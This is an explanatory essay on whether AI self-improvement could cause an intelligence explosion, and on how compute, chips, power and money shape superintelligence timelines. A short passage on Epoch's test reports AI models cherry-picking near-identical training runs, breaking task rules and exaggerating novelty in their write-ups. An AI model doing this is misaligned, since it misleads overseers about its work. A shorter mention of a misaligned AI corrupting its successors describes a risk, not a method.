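Sceptics answer that a technique that improves a small model may not help a large one, so the experiments that matter may be those close in size to the biggest training runs. If each uses 1% of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time. Better algorithms would not raise that number, because developers would also use them to make their largest models more capable, and the experiments would still need to be close to that scale.

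Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. It also points out that over the past decade the biggest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Algorithms kept improving anyway, so researchers can evidently manage with fewer such experiments to some extent. But AI companies were also hiring fast in those years, and nobody knows how far extra labour can keep compensating for fewer experiments.

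AI might also improve by routes that need few large experiments, such as better training data or better software around an existing model. In the production function with a negative ρ, progress stalls when either input runs short. Forethought thinks AI research may instead have several routes to progress, any one of which would be enough.

Much of Forethought's case depends on its judgement of how fast research could get. A ρ of −0.4 implies that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make today's research six times as fast, and Forethought finds any maximum below ten times implausible. It reached this view by talking to AI researchers and thinking through what plentiful labour could do, such as designing much better experiments and optimising every layer of the software. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept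 the lower maximum.

If ρ is between −0.2 and 0, scarce compute matters little at first. With ten times the labour, progress would be 2.8 to 3.2 times as fast. With a thousand times the labour, it would be 10 to 32 times as fast, and with a hundred thousand times, 20 to 316 times as fast. An explosion could be well under way before a shortage of chips held it back.

Forethought tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defines such an explosion as a rise in effective training compute of at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year, without needing more hardware. Better algorithms would take ten and a half years to produce that rise at the present rate, so research would have to average more than ten times its current pace. That is impossible if ρ, which measures how easily research labour can substitute for compute,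 is −0.4, and takes about a thousand times today's labour if ρ is −0.2, or more if ideas get harder to find. The estimate doesn't count a rise of four orders of magnitude in a year, which would still be alarming.

### Evidence from what AI companies buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. This elasticity, σ, is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will barely change the mix.

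The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices from the cost of renting graphics chips.

Their first model treats compute as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of training runs of the largest size that a company's research compute could support, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

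The same data give opposite results depending on whether a model compares wages with the price of compute or with the cost of a frontier-sized experiment. Suppose, for example, that wages double, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, and the largest training run uses a thousand times as many operations. Relative to wages, compute then costs a twentieth as much, but a frontier-sized experiment costs 50 times as much.

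Over the same period, the company has moved its budget from salaries towards compute. In the first model, compute got cheaper, and the company would make this shift if compute and labour were substitutes. In the second, compute got more expensive, so the shift makes sense only if the company cannot do without compute.

Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, even though they want to measure that number's effect. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

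Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year also differ greatly, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The first model uses better data but fails a basic check. If it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should barely change the elasticity, but the elasticity drops from 2.58 to roughly zero.

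This matters because the two values lead to opposite conclusions in Whitfill and Wu's theory of self-improvement:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research effort that compute and labour produce together, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and φ captures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so F grows with A.

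If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is more than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and growth becomes explosive only when φ alone is more than 1. If φ were that high, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

These conditions apply to growth that never stops accelerating, but an explosion could be dangerous without meeting them. For instance, if σ is 0.83, the ceiling of 32 still allows growth of five orders of magnitude in a year.

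### How strong the feedback loop is now

Another approach is to skip the question of how compute and labour combine and to measure the whole loop by which better AI leads to better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute. Three quantities have to multiply to more than one:

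return to research × research effort gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The first is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research inputs. Both roughly triple each year, so it is about 1. The paper measures the third with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores AI models on a single scale based on their benchmark results. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms) adds about 6.5 points. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

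The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly help programmers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. On these numbers, the loop is about 60% as strong as it would have to be.

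Both figures are uncertain. The engineers estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and it is very likely too high. It also covers only their own work, and research depends on compute too, so the true gain per point over that period was probably below 9%. But 9% is an average, and each new point probably helps more than the last.

The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The paper assumes a threefold improvement each year, but it cites other estimates as high as tenfold. At the tenfold rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

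Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Against the 15% threshold, that would put the present gain at only 1.5% to 3% per index point. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Naam also argues that in OpenAI's data, AI automates only short stretches of the research process, and that each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. He adds that keeping progress accelerating would take exponentially more compute and money, and that AI progress had not yet accelerated.

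The last of these points became much weaker within six weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

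Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic's hardware was growing during this period, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but this finding doesn't cover compute for experiments, which a company has good reason to buy more of when its researchers become more productive.

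Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes this into account and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli assumes that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, research can still speed up on a fixed supply of chips, but doubling its pace takes three and a half times as much labour, compared with twice as much if compute also doubles.

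### Running the AI researchers

AI systems that do research need compute to run, so scarce compute could hold them back even if their experiments needed none. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines this limit and distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

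If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow everything else down. Improving only capability makes the company spread the same chips over more tasks without adding AI labour. A lasting acceleration therefore needs both to improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which must be above 1 for progress to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold, which gives a return on efficiency of 1.07, only just above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research thus makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 that the next doubling requires. Tadepalli derives a return on capability of 3.45, well above 1, from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency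 and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of cases.

The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. These could only add obstacles, so 49% is probably somewhat high, even as a summary of the model's inputs.

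### Whether better algorithms need bigger computers

Many of these calculations assume that an algorithmic improvement helps equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence against this from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Over five years, these rates would compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. Some gains from better algorithms may therefore appear only when models are trained with more compute.

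The paper illustrates the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With training compute fixed at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further, even to a million, adds nothing. AI researchers in this situation could invent far better algorithms and have no computer large enough to benefit from them.

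Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers simply because companies kept buying larger computers. If hardware stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. AI research could then stall less on fixed chips than one would predict from the historical pattern. The pattern is still a problem for any forecast that assumes software progress made while compute grew rapidly would continue without that growth.

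A more basic problem is that today's AI systems are not yet very good at inventing training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had to develop a new method for improving an already trained model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced this method.

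On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this and for parts that broke the task's rules. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and their write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were. Two newer models failed to fully match the paper's results, though they had probably seen the paper in training.

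*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a related experiment that measured how much AI systems gain from spending more on a single problem. The systems tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first speedups cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors spent about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain, and their returns fell off much more slowly.

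These results count against Forethought's hope that AI researchers would make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, since the models in Epoch's test wasted some of their experiments. However, the test covers only one method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from poor to better than the best people within a few years because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. One weakness in this comparison is that practising AI research uses up scarce compute. Checking a training method means training models, whereas checking a formal proof takes fairly little compute.

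### A software explosion would be harder to govern

If self-improvement requires new factories and data centres, governments can monitor their construction and intervene. But a software explosion could happen in existing data centres without any new chips, so counting chips would not reveal it.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives several reasons why rapid self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. It would leave less chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems, and it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, company deliberation or society's ability to respond. A single misaligned AI could also deliberately corrupt all its successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also warns that rapid change could give elites a temporary surge in power, which they could use to capture institutions.

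Ord also identifies a possible brake, the time it takes to get from one AI to its improved successor. However large each improvement is, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless this interval shrinks towards zero. If every step needed a new three-month training run, a rise of five orders of magnitude in one year would require an 18-fold gain at each of the four steps. On fixed chips, a training run gets shorter only if it uses fewer operations. Three months is not a firm minimum, though, because developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

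*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act. One option, which Tadepalli favours in an analysis of Anthropic, is to restrict the compute that companies use for research.

How much a cap on experimental compute would slow AI research depends on ρ. If ρ is clearly negative and AI labour is plentiful, the pace of research is roughly proportional to experimental compute, so halving that compute would halve the pace. If ρ is zero, halving it slows research by only 29%, and a company could recover the loss by doubling its AI labour, which better algorithms would let it do on the same chips. The cap would therefore be least effective when ρ is zero, which is also when self-improvement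 could go fastest.

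## How power, chips and money affect when superintelligence arrives

Companies buy far more chips every year, although the debate about a software explosion assumes a fixed stock. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive therefore has to account for both better algorithms and a growing supply of chips, electricity and money, and for the fact that this supply may grow more slowly in a few years.

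### From a compute requirement to a date

A compute-based forecast needs an estimate of how much effective compute the goal requires, how much is available today and how fast the amount grows. The date then follows from one division:

years to wait = log₁₀(required ÷ available effective compute) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

If superintelligence requires a million times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, reaching it will take six years.

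The faster compute grows, the less an error in estimating how much compute superintelligence needs will shift the forecast of when it arrives. If the estimate is ten times too low, the forecast is one year too early when compute grows tenfold a year, and more than three years too early when compute doubles each year.

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020, while at the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train such an AI using "biological anchors", such as the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood (about 10²⁴ FLOP) and the computation all nervous systems did during evolution (about 10⁴¹ FLOP). Cotra then weighted the anchors by plausibility, projected trends in algorithms, chip prices and budgets,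 and got a median date of about 2050.

Two years later, Cotra moved the median to 2040. Algorithms have also improved much faster than the 2020 forecast assumed. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given result to halve roughly every two to three years, but at the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues use, it halves in under eight months.

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that the largest training runs could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, reaching about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that electricity and chip manufacturing were the most likely obstacles. As far as outsiders can tell, growth has kept to that path. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching the 2030 figure would take a 400-fold increase, or a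 little over four years of fourfold growth. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, so a recent slowdown might not show up yet.

### How fast chips, power and spending are growing

Outsiders can track chip sales more easily than training runs. Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. Growth has since slowed slightly, to 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips.

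The leading companies have grown faster than the world total. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power roughly tripled each year, but its compute grew about fourfold because newer chips are more energy-efficient. OpenAI's spending on compute is still growing threefold a year, and Anthropic's is growing fourfold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

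At the largest single data centres, too, computing capacity is growing faster than power. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for power at ten months, or 2.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI expects no site to have much more computing capacity than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee until the second half of 2027, but expects growth to return to trend soon afterwards.

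The biggest cloud and internet companies pay for most of this construction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that their capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. By mid-2026 they were on course to spend more than their businesses bring in, so further growth increasingly depends on borrowing.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips for long. Together they probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a 20% share would become 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

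After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the leading companies' compute will grow more slowly, though even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

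*Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that the raw speed of the computers that train frontier models will grow more slowly after 2028. It calculates that this speed will have grown about 160-fold, or about 3.55-fold a year, between the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and the one OpenAI planned to use in Abilene, Texas, in 2026.

### Which shortage comes first

Demand for AI computing already seems to be outrunning supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, the world's chips could produce. It assumes that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, all run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model processes a whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes one token at a time. The chips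 have to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write.

Longer prompts take more arithmetic and memory. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million in response to 128,000-token prompts, which can occur when an AI agent works on a large program. Epoch puts demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, and thinks demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. The highest demand estimate is already eight times the capacity for long prompts, and at those growth rates it would catch up with the capacity for short prompts in about 18 months.

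Epoch calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because it does not know how large the models behind current demand are. *Ways to think about token pricing* compares such calculations to trying in 1998 to forecast the broadband market five years ahead. Prices and service limits are better evidence than these estimates. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply.

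The shortage could delay superintelligence or bring it sooner. Chips cannot train models or run experiments while they are serving customers, but the customers' payments help finance the next data centre.

Money does not seem to be the scarcest input yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover most of any losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying, and most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection at 8.5%, so they evidently consider Anthropic risky but are still willing to finance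 it.

The Information argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that one gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and McKinsey's projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Total investment could then approach $7 trillion. Both views may be right about different years, because lenders have found tens of billions of dollars for one company but might still refuse to lend trillions.

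Fear of buying too much computing capacity can also slow construction. *The Compute Crunch* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. A company therefore has to commit before it knows whether its revenue will cover the cost.

Even with funding, a developer cannot get electricity to a site quickly. Epoch lists large power connections, completed grid studies, permits and equipment among the scarce inputs. Anthropic's programme uses five sites controlled by several developers, so it does not have to wait for one company to prepare them all. The chip analyst Dylan Patel is less worried about power. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of Patel's views, the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year through gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, and memory and processor chips will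 be the limits on AI by 2030.

More factories would ease a chip shortage, but Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading one takes about two years. The largest data centres can take longer. The developer Crusoe planned to bring its Abilene site to 1.2 gigawatts within two years, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years. If a company can build a site ten times larger every two years, its largest site grows 3.2-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold if each tenfold increase takes four years.

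On this evidence, powered sites and finished chips are the tightest limits on compute now. Memory and chip factories will probably matter most over the next few years, and money towards 2030, when the spending needed becomes large relative to the whole economy. This order is uncertain, but each shortage would slow the growth of compute rather than stop it.

### What a slowdown would do to the date

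Suppose superintelligence requires a million times today's effective compute. Nobody knows the real figure, but this one illustrates how much a slowdown could matter.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Yearly growth from better software | Years to gain six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 5 |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 9 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 17 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.34-fold | 20 |
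| 1.5-fold | 10-fold | 5 |

If spending stopped rising, better chips alone would increase compute about 1.5-fold a year. This slowdown would delay superintelligence by about four years if software keeps improving at its present rate, and by about twelve if software progress also slows to 1.5-fold a year. If AI researchers instead raise software progress to tenfold a year, the slowdown in compute causes no delay. The arrival date therefore depends mostly on how software progress responds to slower compute growth.

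Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a very tight link. In their model, only experiments improve algorithms, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After a short adjustment, this gives:

growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the rate of algorithmic progress. The table's 20-year row shows the result of this proportional slowdown.

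Whitfill and colleagues measure an AI's capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. They tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms within each family but differ in training compute. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the time horizon by about the same factor, although the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

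The paper then uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2029, but with the slowdown it would take until 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

AI has since improved much faster than the trend behind this forecast. Whitfill and colleagues started from the average for 2019 to 2025, when the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If that pace continues, AI will reach month-long tasks, or about 167 working hours, in under ten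 months. If the growth rate halves immediately, it will take about 19 months, still well before 2029.

Compute does not seem to have caused the faster pace. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If they still grew in proportion, compute would now have to grow about tenfold a year, but OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. The fast trend was already visible in January, when METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

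AI's own contribution to research may explain part of the difference. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only while compute, rather than labour, limits progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Another part of the difference may be temporary, because companies have been moving compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and they cannot keep increasing its share of compute indefinitely.

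The time horizon is also an imperfect measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This cannot explain the recent speed of progress, because the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

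*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doing so changes the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, although the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large shifts a forecast by only about four months.

More seriously, METR's time horizon mainly covers work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If superintelligence depends on this kind of judgement, extrapolating from coding tasks will give too early a date.

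Short-term predictions have been unstable too. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January predictions much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original guess but was measured on a different set of tasks.

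### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The need for more compute would continue after AI reaches human level. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, a company that could run 1,000 copies of a human-level system could run 100 million five years later.

Better algorithms would account for a factor of about 240 in that 100,000-fold increase, and most of the rest would have to come from spending. If spending on hardware grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow 98-fold over five years. One company might achieve this by taking chips from others, but the industry as a whole could not without transforming the economy, because 98 times $770 billion is about $75 trillion, well over half of current world output.

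By one conservative estimate, better chips and algorithms would make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper to run each year, even with no growth in spending. At that rate, the same budget would support about a million copies of the AI after five years. That workforce would be a hundred times smaller than if spending had grown, but still larger than almost any human organisation.

But more copies do not guarantee superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced systems might each need far more compute, and that companies might use new capacity for research or simulations. They also consider whether capability might rise only steadily while compute grows exponentially, which would make progress slow.

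Mikhail Burtsev, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of this transition from the question of whether AI progress feeds on itself. The paper borrows an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. Its reproduction number for AI is:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, and χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment. The hardening rate σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

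In one scenario, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2, so R starts at 0.75. R rises slightly above 1 as AI research becomes more automated, then falls again as ideas get harder to find. Extra compute can make progress faster throughout without changing R, because it speeds up the gains and the depletion of easy ideas equally.

In the model, the time from AGI to ASI depends heavily on the strength of the feedback, a. It falls from 72 years with no feedback to about 12 years when a is 3 and less than six months when a is 15. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev chose the values of a without direct evidence and based the model's timescale on surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050, far later than many would say now.

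Physical headroom is the compute available when the software for AGI is ready, divided by the compute AGI needs. If ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, as Burtsev assumes, and capacity grows 28% a year, eightfold headroom lets capacity reach the ASI level in about 10 years. Hardware then causes no delay in the scenario where ASI software takes 12 years. With twofold headroom, capacity takes nearly 16 years to reach that level, which delays ASI by almost four years. With headroom of 0.75, even AGI arrives about a year late, and ASI takes another 18 years.

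Headroom matters most when software improves fastest. Suppose ASI needs a hundred times as much compute as AGI, and existing chips can supply eight times AGI's requirement. If the software step took less than six months, the world would still wait 10 years for enough hardware. The wait would be about two years if compute grew 3.75-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. Better algorithms could remove the wait by cutting ASI's requirement to eight times AGI's, which the existing chips could meet.

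### Short and long forecasts

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters gave very different dates, partly because they were forecasting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is far short of superintelligence. In their report, Genewein, Legg and colleagues write that progress might continue without major blockers until at least the end of the decade, by which time effective compute would have grown about a thousandfold.

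Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. A chip shortage would undermine this forecast only if it kept AI from learning other fields the way it learned mathematics.

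In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Compute has a larger role in this view. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil argued that each major new ability had taken several orders of magnitude more compute, and that the economy could supply only a few more orders of magnitude before growth had to slow.

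A slowdown that starts around 2028 would therefore affect these forecasts very differently. Companies have already ordered much of the hardware they will use in 2027, so a later shortage can hardly change Legg's date. A shortage would have a little more time to affect Patel's date of 2030, and more than a decade to affect Erdil's date of 2040. If AI has not reached superintelligence by about 2030, each later year will probably add less effective compute than the years before it, unless AI has greatly sped up software progress by then.

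## Whether a delay makes the later arrival safer

A shortage of chips, power or money could postpone superintelligence by several years, and a treaty could postpone it for longer. Researchers might use the extra time to make AI safer. But chips and better algorithms might pile up until developers could use them all at once, which would make the arrival more abrupt. Some people who take existential risk seriously have opposed pausing AI development because it could create this "compute overhang".

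### Hardware and algorithmic overhangs

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang", in which computers keep getting cheaper while researchers struggle to find the algorithms for general intelligence. By the time someone finds them, there is enough hardware to run a vast number of copies of the resulting AI, and AIs could soon outnumber people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated spare hardware as a reason the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might be fast. In *Hardware overhang*, the research group AI Impacts also uses the term for hardware that people could divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists.

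In these accounts, missing software holds AI back, whereas the more recent debate about pausing AI concerns a ban on training more capable models. Such a ban could produce a hardware overhang, because companies would keep buying chips, and an algorithmic overhang, because researchers would keep finding methods that developers may not yet use at full scale.

The algorithmic kind is harder to prevent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps might slow it if they were 10 to 100 times lower than the compute used for frontier models in 2025.

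### The argument against pausing

The argument has four premises:

1. The halt is temporary.
2. Chips and algorithms keep improving while it lasts.
3. Developers use the backlog almost at once when it ends.
4. A sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years.

Suppose governments stop all large training runs for three years. Computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has at the largest data centres, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The effective compute available for a training run then grows 9.9-fold a year, and after three years it is 9.9³, or about 970, times what developers had at the start.

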